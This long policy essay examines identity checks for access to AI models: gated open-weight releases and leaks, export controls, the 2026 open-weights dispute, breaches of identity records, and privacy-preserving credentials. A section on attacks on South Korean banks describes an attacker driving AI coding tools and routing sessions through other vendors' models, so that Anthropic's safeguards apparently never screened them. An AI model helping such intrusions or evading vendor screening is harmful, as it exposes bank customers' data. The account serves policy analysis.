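| Regional exclusion | Declares that they are not in an excluded place | A country and perhaps a network address | Sometimes the network address |
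| Approval of named researchers | Applies and waits for a decision | A name and an institution | A reviewer who contacts the institution |

Meta's form for its later Llama models asks for a name, date of birth, country and employer, but not for a document to prove any of them. In the terms of the bank rule, Meta identifies customers without verifying their identity. Its licence for Llama 4 gives no rights to companies and individuals based in the European Union, and Tencent has excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea from the licences of some of its models. Both companies probably exclude these places more to avoid legal duties there than to keep dangerous people away.

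Google DeepMind went further with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules. Since November 2024, academic researchers have had to apply for its weights. The terms forbid them to share the file, but even this stricter process doesn't check identities after delivery.

### One file after the first download

Suppose a developer puts a 70-billion-parameter model in a gated repository and approves a student named Ines to download it. The model takes up 140 gigabytes. Ines compresses it to about 35 gigabytes by storing each parameter in four bits instead of sixteen, and posts the smaller version for other students.

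| Where the file is | Whom the developer can identify | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | Its staff | Keep the model private |
| The gated repository | Everyone who applies | Refuse an applicant or close the repository |
| Ines's computer | Ines, the last identified person | Withdraw her licence or sue her |
| The compressed copy in an ungated repository | Perhaps the account that posted it | Ask the host to remove it |
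| A mirror on a foreign website | Usually nobody | Ask a host that may not answer |
| A peer-to-peer network | At most, the network addresses of people sharing it at that moment | Very little |

On a peer-to-peer network, each person who downloads a model also sends pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Compression also makes copies harder to find. A host can recognize an exact copy from a short fingerprint computed from the file, but compressing a model changes its weights and therefore the fingerprint, so the host would have to compare the models themselves.

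Ines may not have broken any rule. The licence for Llama 2, for example, allows people to redistribute the model as long as they include the licence. Meta records the first recipients but doesn't require them to check anyone they pass the model on to.

### The leak of the first Llama

Meta set stricter access rules for the first Llama models, which it announced on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights for noncommercial research to people in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories, and decided on applications case by case. On 3 March, somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan to a peer-to-peer download of the weights. Another person proposed adding the link to Meta's own instructions for the model, with the stated aim of saving the company bandwidth.

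Meta sent copyright notices to websites that carried copies or links. Some sites complied, but people also shared the file directly with each other, without a host that could remove it. Within about a week of the leak, a programmer published software that could run the smallest model on a laptop. Meta doesn't seem to have publicly identified the person who leaked the weights.

The size of the approved group probably mattered as much as how carefully Meta chose it. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *p* of sharing the file, the chance that at least one does is

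1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person's chance of leaking the model, *p*, is one in 1,000, a group of 100 has about a 10 percent chance of a leak, and a group of 3,000 has about a 95 percent chance. An identity check can lower *p*, because people who have given their names may fear the consequences. But *p* must be very low to make a leak unlikely when a model is popular. Meta later said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to Llama.

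The leak showed that Meta's access restrictions had failed, but not that the model was dangerous. Llama was well behind the best closed models of the time, and no known catastrophe followed. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 to almost anyone who accepted its licence, including businesses.

### How quickly later models escaped their gates

No published study seems to have measured systematically how quickly gated models reappear without a gate. The best-known cases suggest days or less:

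| Model | Who was supposed to have it | When others could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (February 2023) | Approved researchers | After a week |
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | People who accepted Meta's licence | Within about a day, from ungated copies |
| An unreleased Mistral model | Early customers | January 2024, after an unknown delay |
| Llama 3.1, largest version (July 2024) | Nobody outside Meta and its partners before release | About a day before release |

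These are cases that people noticed, and a gate that prevents leaks goes unreported. AlphaFold 3's gate may have worked, since the model's weights don't seem to have leaked as publicly. If so, that is evidence against the cost model's prediction that widely wanted weights soon leak. But other groups published similar models within months, so researchers had less reason to want a leaked copy.

The Mistral case shows how an identity check could still provide evidence of who leaked a model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy. A developer that gives each recipient a slightly different file may be able to trace a leaked copy to its original recipient. This is practical for a few dozen customers but not for a model that thousands of people copy from one another.

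### The American control on model weights

The US government tried to control weights in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless the recipient was headquartered in the United States or a close ally. Such recipients would have had to store the weights in a facility that met BIS security guidelines. The rule also covered fine-tuned versions, as well as weights that foreign companies produced with chips under American export law.

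BIS also added a warning sign to its know-your-customer guidance for cloud providers. A provider that helped train a covered model for a company based outside the allied countries was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model, so the check would have come before the weights existed.

The rule exempted published weights. BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and American export law generally doesn't restrict published information. BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since requiring a licence for them would have achieved little when foreigners could already download a more powerful model. The newsletter From the New World, which otherwise opposed the rule, argued that the exemption for open models was right because poorer countries need cheap models that they can adapt.

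The exemption gave developers an incentive to publish their models, because a company needed a licence to send a powerful model to one foreign customer but not to publish it worldwide. Developers of smart contracts had a similar reason to give up control after *Van Loon*. But few AI companies were likely to give away their best product just to avoid applying for a licence.

Morrison Foerster reports that the rule of 19 November 2026 removed the category for model weights. BIS says it never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so nobody knows how well the control would have worked.

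In practice, the government's first export control on a model was an order to a single company. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day. Z.ai must have prepared the model long before the order, though Lawfare calls the release "the market's reply".

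Anthropic could switch its models back on when the government lifted the controls later that month. The developer of an open-weight model would have had to sort foreigners from Americans before the first download and couldn't have corrected a mistake afterward.

### The dispute after Kimi K3

The argument over open weights intensified in July 2026, when the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reacted by threatening to sanction Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft", and that a day later White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while avoiding detection. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials suggested retaliating with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese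 open models.

Much of the industry objected. A 24 July letter urged the government not to restrict open weights prematurely, arguing that they widen access and give users more control over how they use AI. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that more than 270 organizations had signed by 3 August. Masnick (2026) writes that Nvidia put the letter together and that OpenAI and Google signed only after people noticed their absence.

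Anthropic did not sign. It says it opposes a ban on open-weight models, but Masnick argues that the restrictions it favors would remove what makes the models useful. The companies' positions fit their interests. Nvidia sells chips no matter whose models run on them, while Anthropic has released no open-weight models and competes with those that others give away.

| Position | Who holds it | Main argument |
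|---|---|---|
| Restrict or ban Chinese open models | Some officials and security analysts | The models bring security risks and reward theft |
| Leave open weights alone for now | Nvidia, Microsoft and the letter's other signatories | Limits would hurt American users and developers |
| Punish fraud, not distillation or open release | Fedasiuk | Honest companies distill models too, and nobody can enforce a ban |
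| Allow open release, but require developers to reduce risks | Tech Policy Press | The risks are foreseeable whether or not a company publishes the weights |

Fedasiuk's proposal would penalize a company the government can name. He concedes that preventing fraudulent distillation would slow Chinese laboratories but not stop them, because much of their progress comes from their own research. Sanctions on Moonshot also wouldn't remove K3 from the computers of people who already have it.

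Sanctions on the model itself would raise the question of ownership that the court faced in *Van Loon*. Moonshot could claim to own K3 more plausibly than anyone could claim to own Tornado Cash's pools, because Moonshot licenses the model. But the same sanctions law protects trade in "informational materials", and lawyers could argue that published weights qualify.

Few people in this debate defend mandatory identity checks on downloads. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to adopt KYC checks, which would destroy open access while doing little to prevent domestic misuse. This objection is strong for models that anyone can already copy, but weaker for a new model with a dangerous ability, because the rule may be meant to limit open access to it.

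### What the bills in Congress would do

Recent bills would put the duty on developers instead of users. A September draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By early December, three more detailed proposals were under discussion. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to test advanced models and block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company released an advanced model.

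According to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, the Ban Superintelligence Act would require companies to get a permit from a new federal department before they could even work on advanced AI, and the worst violators could face 20 years in prison. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez support the bill.

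Approval before release suits open weights better than a check on each downloader, because a regulator can't recall weights once they are published. Approval also requires the government to judge a few developers instead of thousands of strangers. But a Chinese laboratory can publish its model without American approval, and Americans can download it. To prevent that, the government would have to act against American hosts and users, which is much harder to reconcile with free speech.

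Even an approval rule for American developers might conflict with the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include protections for speech. The Supreme Court has long required such protections from film censors, who had to decide quickly and allow prompt court review of any refusal. Weights resemble the program code in the mixer cases, but almost no one can read billions of numbers as an expression of ideas.

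### How far weights resemble an immutable contract

Nobody can withdraw an immutable smart contract or a published model, and many computers keep each of them available. The comparison fails in several other respects:

| | Immutable mixer | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can a user change it? | No | Yes, and can remove its safeguards |
| Does it age? | Slowly | Within months, as better models appear |
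| What does it cost to use? | A network fee | Little for a small model, a costly server for a large one |
| Does it need other users? | Yes, to hide among | No |

Sanctions made Tornado Cash less useful to thieves by driving away the honest users they hid among. A similar ban on an open-weight model would not have this effect, because a criminal's copy would work just as well even if every law-abiding person deleted theirs.

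Large models are easier to restrict than a cryptocurrency mixer because they need expensive hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, about the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2 of 2025, takes up 500 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. The best gaming cards have about 32 gigabytes of memory each, so the model would need 16 of them, plus more memory to handle users' requests. Most people would rent a server. At about $50 an hour for eight B200 chips, a month of constant use costs about $36,000, but an afternoon costs about $200. Hardware is therefore a much more serious obstacle to running a large service than to completing a single task.

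A leaked model does less damage in some cases as it becomes outdated. A company that wanted the best model would now gain nothing from the first Llama. But a model that can help someone find a certain kind of software flaw keeps that ability when a better model comes out, and it becomes less dangerous only if defenders fix the flaws.

### What the gap between open and closed models is worth

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months in general and by roughly four to seven months in hacking, so a vendor's identity check can keep new abilities from unvetted users for only about that long. Suppose a company releases a closed model in January and lets only vetted customers use its hacking abilities. If open models catch up in six months, a criminal can download a model with the same abilities in July and no longer needs a false account. Epoch AI's 2025 finding on smaller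 models suggests that a comparable model that runs on a consumer graphics card might follow by the next January, and then the criminal wouldn't need a cloud provider either.

The real dates could be later, because small models may do better on tests than on difficult work, and April's jump in hacking ability may take longer to match. A six-month delay is still useful if defenders use it to fix the flaws the new model can find. It is much less useful against dangers nobody can patch, such as help with a biological weapon.

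The same reasoning applies to identity checks on open-weight models. If an American company required a passport to download its model, criminals could still use the best open model available without a check. They would lose only whatever advantage the American model had over that one, which will often be small or nonexistent as long as Chinese laboratories publish strong models under licences like GLM-5.2's.

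### The attacks on South Korean financial companies

A hacking campaign in autumn 2026 shows which of these checks a real attacker might have faced. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) reports that seven South Korean financial companies, including Shinhan Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank, lost data on roughly 68,000 people. On 7 October the American security company CrowdStrike published its findings in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026).

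According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), the attacker broke into one bank's loan inquiry service for brokers and another's mobile system for employees. The tools came from several companies and countries:

| Tool | What it is | How the attacker used it |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEX | Open-source Chinese software that uses AI models to test a network's defenses | To carry out the attacks |
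| DeepSeek v4.1-flash | A Chinese model | As the main model behind ARTEX |
| GLM-5.3 | A model from Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI | In additional coding sessions |
| Grok 4.6 | A model from the American company xAI | In additional coding sessions |
| Claude Code | Anthropic's coding tool, which can also run other companies' models | To manage those sessions |

A check on downloads would probably have missed all of this. ARTEX is a program, not a model, and the attacker doesn't appear to have downloaded DeepSeek's model either. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike as saying that the attacker likely accessed the model through an API reseller. Even where weights are available, someone may prefer to pay a few cents for access rather than rent a server.

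Anthropic's role is unclear. The Korea Times writes that the attacker asked Claude where to sell stolen Korean data, but Bot Mutiny notes that at least some of the Claude Code sessions ran on GLM and Grok. Requests in those sessions would have gone to other vendors, so Anthropic's safeguards might never have screened them.

CrowdStrike found its suspect because the attacker had left folders open on a server. The folders contained records of the coding sessions, including a request for a CV for a security researcher. The CV described a 26-year-old who had studied at South China University of Technology in Guangdong and, according to Avis, listed the results of the hacking campaign as experience.

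This lead does not prove the attacker's identity. The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026) reports only that the suspect may be a 26-year-old in China, and Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, notes that CrowdStrike could not confirm the link. Avis's headline material calls the hacker "caught" and presents CrowdStrike as moderately confident that he is the man in Guangdong. But The Korea Times quotes CrowdStrike as moderately confident only that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money.

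Avis argues that an identity register for AI users would have done no better, because the attacker was "hiding behind nothing at all". But the attacker probably used a reseller, which suggests some concealment. A verified account at one of the vendors might have given investigators a name to compare with the CV, though that name might have belonged to someone who had sold the account. Investigators can't count on the next attacker to leave the folders open. Later in October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a second group that had combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model, this time against several high-value targets.

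### Where a check could still attach

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The most effective time to act is before publication. A developer can test the model, give vetted security researchers a few weeks with it, and withhold it if the results are bad. The developer needs to identify only the researchers, and it can give them access on its own servers without sharing the weights.

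After a model is published, large hosts can still remove it, ask users to fill in a form before downloading it, or ask people who upload modified versions to identify themselves. These measures would stop some casual users and leave records on people who publish versions with the safeguards removed. Those publishers are fewer than the people who download their versions, and easier to investigate. Determined users would download the model from a mirror, and a host in China has little reason to follow American rules.

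Companies that run open models for paying customers are a more promising place to apply controls, because they receive the requests and can refuse dangerous ones and monitor accounts as vendors of closed models do. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes restrictions on the models themselves, makes the related argument that the companies providing access are often best placed to act. The South Korean attacker seems to have used such a service.

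Many companies can sell access to the same open model, whereas a closed vendor can refuse access to something that only it has. If one company running an open model asks for a passport, a customer can get identical answers from another at nearly the same price. Identity checks on these companies would therefore have to cover most of the market to make evasion much harder, and they would still miss resellers and people with their own servers.

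The case for open release is strongest when a model adds little to what people can already do with downloadable models. Open release lets users keep sensitive data on their own machines, adapt the model to a local language or build defensive tools without asking a vendor, and an identity check would deny criminals almost nothing. Limits are easiest to justify for the first open model with a dangerous ability, because its release gives that ability to everyone the vendors of closed models have refused. A developer that is unsure which kind of model it has can delay the release, since it can't recall the model once people have downloaded it.

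## What the checks cost honest users, and proofs that reveal less

Identity checks collect documents from every customer, although most have no wish to evade the checks. The vendor ends up holding honest customers' passports, but not the passport of a criminal who used a stranger's identity.

### Breaches of identity records

In May 2025 the American exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support agents to steal customer records. The Record's *Nearly 70,000 impacted by Coinbase breach involving $20 million ransom demand* counts 69,461 victims and reports that the stolen data included bank account numbers, balances and photos of passports. The criminals wanted to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their coins. A list of names and balances could also help kidnappers, who had begun to target people in the industry. Coinbase expected to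 spend $180 million to $400 million on its response, or roughly $2,600 to $5,800 per victim.

The chat platform Discord lost documents through a contractor that reviewed appeals about users' ages, and about 70,000 people may have had photos of their ID exposed, according to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025). Anthropic's appeals process for flagged accounts includes a photo ID and selfie check, which can also collect a template of the user's facial geometry, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). An honest user whom Anthropic flags by mistake may therefore have to hand over very sensitive data to correct the mistake.

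In September 2026, the journalist Brian Krebs reported a much larger breach, in which a criminal marketplace was selling scans of 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. The scans came from IDScan.net, a company with about 120 employees whose technology checks licences at some 30,000 locations. *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the company kept all scans by default and that customers on its cheapest plan couldn't change this. Krebs's own stolen record included infrared and ultraviolet images, which show hidden security features. Forgers could use these images to make licences that pass automated checks, so a breach at one company can weaken identity checks at others.

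Many victims of the IDScan breach may not have known about it. *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company's public notice included an instruction to search engines not to list it.

No AI vendor appears to have lost its customers' identity documents so far. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's business systems. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed access to business contacts and some basic account records, but not to users' conversations.

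Persona, the contractor that checks documents for Anthropic, had a smaller exposure in February. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers found nearly 2,500 of its files on the open internet, and that the files showed Persona could run 269 kinds of check, including searches for bad press about a person. Persona's security director replied in *Post-incident review* (Harris, 2026) that the files contained no customer data, only a more readable version of code that visitors' browsers already download. Persona also works for OpenAI, so a breach of its stored documents could affect customers of both companies.

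### People who are refused or locked out

The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Others have a valid passport, but from a country that a vendor doesn't serve. Banks also refuse whole groups because that costs less than examining each customer. Peter Reuter gives a hypothetical example in Maryland Today's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*: a bank closes the account of a Russian student in the United States because the student receives money from home.

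Maryland Today also describes Alida, a retiree and identity theft victim whose bank closed her account after somebody deposited a suspicious $10,000 in it. The closure kept her from receiving her Social Security payments, and no other bank in Maryland would accept her. Her lawyers needed 16 months to clear her name, and the bank never explained what it had done.

Mistakes like this are hard to avoid when criminals are rare. Suppose 10,000 of an AI vendor's million new accounts are fraudulent, and its detector catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It will flag 9,500 fraudulent accounts and 9,900 honest ones. More than half of the people who lose access will have done nothing wrong, even though the detector classifies about 99 percent of all accounts correctly.

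### People who sell their identities

When forged documents stop working, the relay market recruits poor people, so a stricter check can increase the demand for their identities. Someone who sells their identity gets a small payment. If the buyer commits a crime, investigators will find the seller first, and the seller may not know who the buyer is. A vendor that bans the identity also shuts out the seller, who may later want an account.

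Legitimate identity projects can also put pressure on the poor. World, the iris-scanning project formerly called Worldcoin, gave people cryptocurrency for signing up. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority ordered it to stop these payments, saying they could interfere with free consent, especially for people in need.

### How much criminal money the rules recover

Supporters of KYC rules for AI often treat banking as a success, but the authorities recover very little criminal money:

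| Estimate | Recovered each year | Criminal money each year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pol, worldwide | About $3 billion | $3 trillion | 0.1% |
| Europol, European Union, 2010–2014 | €2.4 billion frozen, of which €1.2 billion later confiscated | €110 billion | 2.2% frozen, 1.1% confiscated |
| Later European Union estimate | About €4.1 billion seized | €92–188 billion | 2.2–4.4% |

The first estimate comes from Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021). The second comes from the Irish Examiner's *Europol report shows €2.4bn out of €110bn criminal assets frozen*. The third comes from a report, quoted by Agence Europe, that compared seizures with estimated profits in nine criminal markets. The €4.1 billion figure follows from that report's percentages.

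These numbers are all imprecise. Europol found that most EU countries did not keep central statistics on seizures, and estimates of criminal income depend on many assumptions. The numbers also measure different things. Police may freeze money that a court later returns, and some money would be recovered without any help from banks.

The most widely quoted estimate of money laundering, 2 to 5 percent of world output, dates from 1998. Public Accountant's *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?* converts it to $800 billion to $2 trillion for 2025. Those sums are 2 to 5 percent of $40 trillion, but world output was over $110 trillion, so the same percentages would give at least $2.2 trillion to $5.5 trillion. Pol's $3 billion in recoveries is about 0.4 percent of $800 billion and 0.05 percent of $5.5 trillion.

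Pol estimates that compliance costs more than $300 billion a year, a hundred times the money recovered, but calls the data "poorly validated". Public Accountant cites over $200 billion. The cost would far exceed the money recovered even if both estimates were several times too high.

Defenders of the rules reply that recovery rates leave out deterrence. If someone decides against a crime because the proceeds would be too hard to use, there is no money to recover. Criminals also pay to launder money, as in Haak's model. If they laundered $1 trillion a year at a fee of 6 percent, they would pay $60 billion in fees, although most of that would go to other criminals. The total would be twenty times what Pol says the authorities recover. Judge and Kashyap (2024) add that the American system helps law enforcement, anti-corruption work and sanctions.

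Recovery rates don't count any crime the rules deter, but there is little evidence of how much they deter. *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences* (Levi, 2020) reports that international evaluators assume preventive effects instead of measuring them, and concludes that nobody can yet show that the rules have substantially reduced any type of crime. *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025) finds no evidence that laundering has become rarer, harder or more expensive. The low fees of Chinese money brokers are consistent with this finding.

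There is better evidence that the rules help investigators. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) summarizes American findings, discussed by Nazzari and Reuter, that reports from banks and casinos often support cases against drug traffickers and people smugglers. Identity checks on AI could help investigators in the same way. But AI vendors have no stolen money to recover, so it would be even harder to measure whether the benefits justify the cost. The number of accounts a vendor bans doesn't measure how much harm the bans prevent.

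### Why prompts are more sensitive than payments

A payment record may show that someone paid a clinic, but a conversation with an AI model may show their symptoms, what they fear and what they haven't told their family. People also use models to draft legal complaints, and employees paste in unreleased code and business plans.

Two incidents in 2026 suggest what such records contain. IBTimes UK's *Claude AI-Shared Erotic Role-Play and Legal Advice Surfaced on Google* (2026) reports that conversations shared from Claude turned up in search engines in July. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Under Fire After Researchers Uncover 6,800 Share Links* (2026) reports that in October, researchers looking at public internet records found more than 6,800 links to material shared from Meta's AI assistant. Some of the material was sensitive, and Meta paused the sharing feature. Both incidents involved sharing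 features rather than identity checks, but they would have been much worse if a verified name had been attached to each conversation.

Such a link would also be useful to governments and spies. In *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack*, Smalley (2026) quotes American lawmakers warning that foreign adversaries can "infer Americans' behavior through commercial data linked to government credentials". People who know a vendor has their passport may also avoid asking about an illness, a crime they witnessed or a government they dislike.

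It is safest never to link a user's name to a conversation, because a court can order a vendor to keep conversations it promised to delete. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and the general order lasted about four months.

### How to prove a fact without showing a document

Most vendors that ask for a passport need only a few facts from it. Suppose a vendor needs to know that Lina is over 18 and that she isn't on a sanctions list. A zero-knowledge proof lets her show this without giving her name:

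1. Lina shows her passport to an issuer, such as a government office. Her phone creates a secret number that the issuer never sees.
2. The issuer gives her a digital credential that ties her details to the secret number. It adds a signature that anyone can check but only the issuer can make.
3. The vendor sends her phone the conditions it wants her to meet, along with a fresh random number.
4. Her phone produces a proof that it holds a credential from an accepted issuer and that the details in it meet the conditions. The proof includes the random number, so nobody can copy it and use it again later.
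5. The vendor checks the proof with the issuer's public key. It learns that Lina meets the conditions but not her name or date of birth.

The vendor may also want to limit her to one account. Her phone can then compute a tag from her secret number and the vendor's name:

tag = hash(secret number, vendor's name)

A hash is a scrambled value that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original. Lina always gets the same tag at the same vendor, so the vendor notices if she tries to open a second account. At another vendor she gets a different tag, and the two vendors can't match the tags. The proof also shows that her phone computed the tag correctly. Tornado Cash uses serial numbers in much the same way to stop people from withdrawing a deposit twice.

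Lina's phone can prove that she is not on a list if the list is in numerical order. Suppose the list contains the identity numbers 100, 250 and 400, and hers is 317. Her phone proves that her number falls between two neighbouring entries, without revealing which ones. Real sanctions lists contain names with several spellings and often no identity number, so the issuer would probably have to compare the names itself and sign a statement that Lina was not listed on a given date.

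### Privacy pools, personhood credentials and the European wallet

Privacy pools apply this idea to cryptocurrency mixers. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, and four coauthors described these pools in 2023. Suppose a pool has 1,000 deposits and investigators have linked 30 of them to thefts. Someone publishes a list of the other 970. An honest user can prove that their withdrawal comes from a deposit on that list without showing which one, but a thief can't. The honest user's withdrawal could therefore match any of the 970 deposits, while stolen money can no longer be mistaken for one of them.

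0xbow launched a privacy pool on Ethereum in March 2025. The company screens deposits before adding them to its approved list, and users whose deposits it rejects can withdraw their money publicly. By late 2025 the service had handled only about $6 million, less than Tornado Cash handled in a typical week of 2024. A privacy pool checks where coins came from but not who owns them, and it can't stop a thief who withdraws before investigators discover the theft.

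Personhood credentials show that an account belongs to a real person without revealing who it is. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed them in 2024, mainly as a defence against large numbers of fake accounts run by AI. Each issuer gives a person only one credential, which they can use on different websites without the sites being able to link their accounts. World's iris-based ID is the largest such system, with well over ten million users, but regulators in several countries have restricted it. Major AI vendors don't generally require a personhood credential to open an account.

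The EU digital identity wallet has more government support. European law requires every member state to offer its citizens and residents at least one wallet by late December 2026, and banks and some other businesses will have to accept it about a year later. People can choose whether to use it. Some countries will miss the deadline, including Germany, which plans to launch in January 2027. There is little evidence yet of how people will use the wallets.

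The wallet lets people reveal one detail at a time. An issuer scrambles each detail separately and signs the scrambled versions. To prove her age, Lina reveals only the field that says she is over 18. This is simpler than a zero-knowledge proof but less private, because two companies that see the same signature can tell they are dealing with the same person. Issuers can reduce this risk by giving her a batch of single-use credentials, but an issuer that shares records with a vendor could still identify her. European law encourages zero-knowledge proofs but doesn't require every wallet to have them from the start.

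### What proofs can protect

Thieves who broke into a vendor that used these proofs would find tags instead of passport scans, and they couldn't use the tags to open a bank account in someone else's name. The issuer would still have identity records, but a government that issues passports already has them. This would be much better than a market in which every shop, exchange and AI vendor may send copies of the same licence to a different contractor.

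Even with the proof, the vendor could still identify Lina in other ways. If she pays by card, the vendor may see her name. Her network address gives a rough location, and her prompts may include her CV. For users to get the proof's full benefit, vendors would have to separate payment records from conversations and delete both sooner.

The one-account rule would also make bulk evasion harder, because a campaign like the one Alibaba is accused of running would need a different person for every account. Each ban would also end one person's access to that vendor. A vendor can already enforce a similar limit by recording passport numbers, but tags would let it do so without storing those numbers.

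### Renting a credential

A proof can show that a valid credential was used to open an account, but not that the credential's owner is the one typing. A willing owner can open an account and hand it to a relay operator, or keep the phone and approve each login for a fee. The vendor can ask for a new face scan from time to time, but the owner can take that scan too, as people do when they sell verified exchange accounts.

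Privacy can make these sales harder to detect. A vendor that collects passports might notice that 500 customers from the same small town signed up in one week. With zero-knowledge proofs, it would learn only that all 500 are adults, though it could still compare how the accounts behave.

The proof also leaves out the name that investigators would want after a crime. One remedy is to encrypt the name so that a separate body can decrypt it under a court order. This preserves evidence without giving the vendor copies of customers' passports, but criminals and governments would have a strong reason to target whoever holds the key.

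### Choosing issuers and cancelling credentials

A vendor must decide which issuers to trust. If it accepts credentials from only a few wealthy governments, it shuts out many honest people. If it accepts them from every government, a hostile one can issue credentials to thousands of people who don't exist. The proof would be valid under either policy, because it shows only that the issuer signed the statement. For the same reason, it can't reveal a shell company's true parent if the issuer doesn't know it.

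Accepting credentials from several issuers would help people whom one issuer refuses, but it would weaken the one-account rule. Someone with credentials from three issuers could open three accounts unless the issuers compared their records, and comparing them would create another large collection of personal data.

Issuers also have to cancel credentials when someone loses a phone, dies or is added to a sanctions list. They can publish a list of cancelled credentials and let each user prove that theirs isn't on it. They can also make credentials expire after a day or a week, which limits how long a stolen one works but requires the phone to contact the issuer more often. A person without a reliable connection could therefore lose access.

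If banks, shops and AI vendors all relied on the same credential, cancelling it by mistake could shut its owner out of all of them at once, much as Alida found that no other bank would take her. Separate bans at each vendor limit that damage, but they also let a fraudster caught by one vendor use the same credential at the next.
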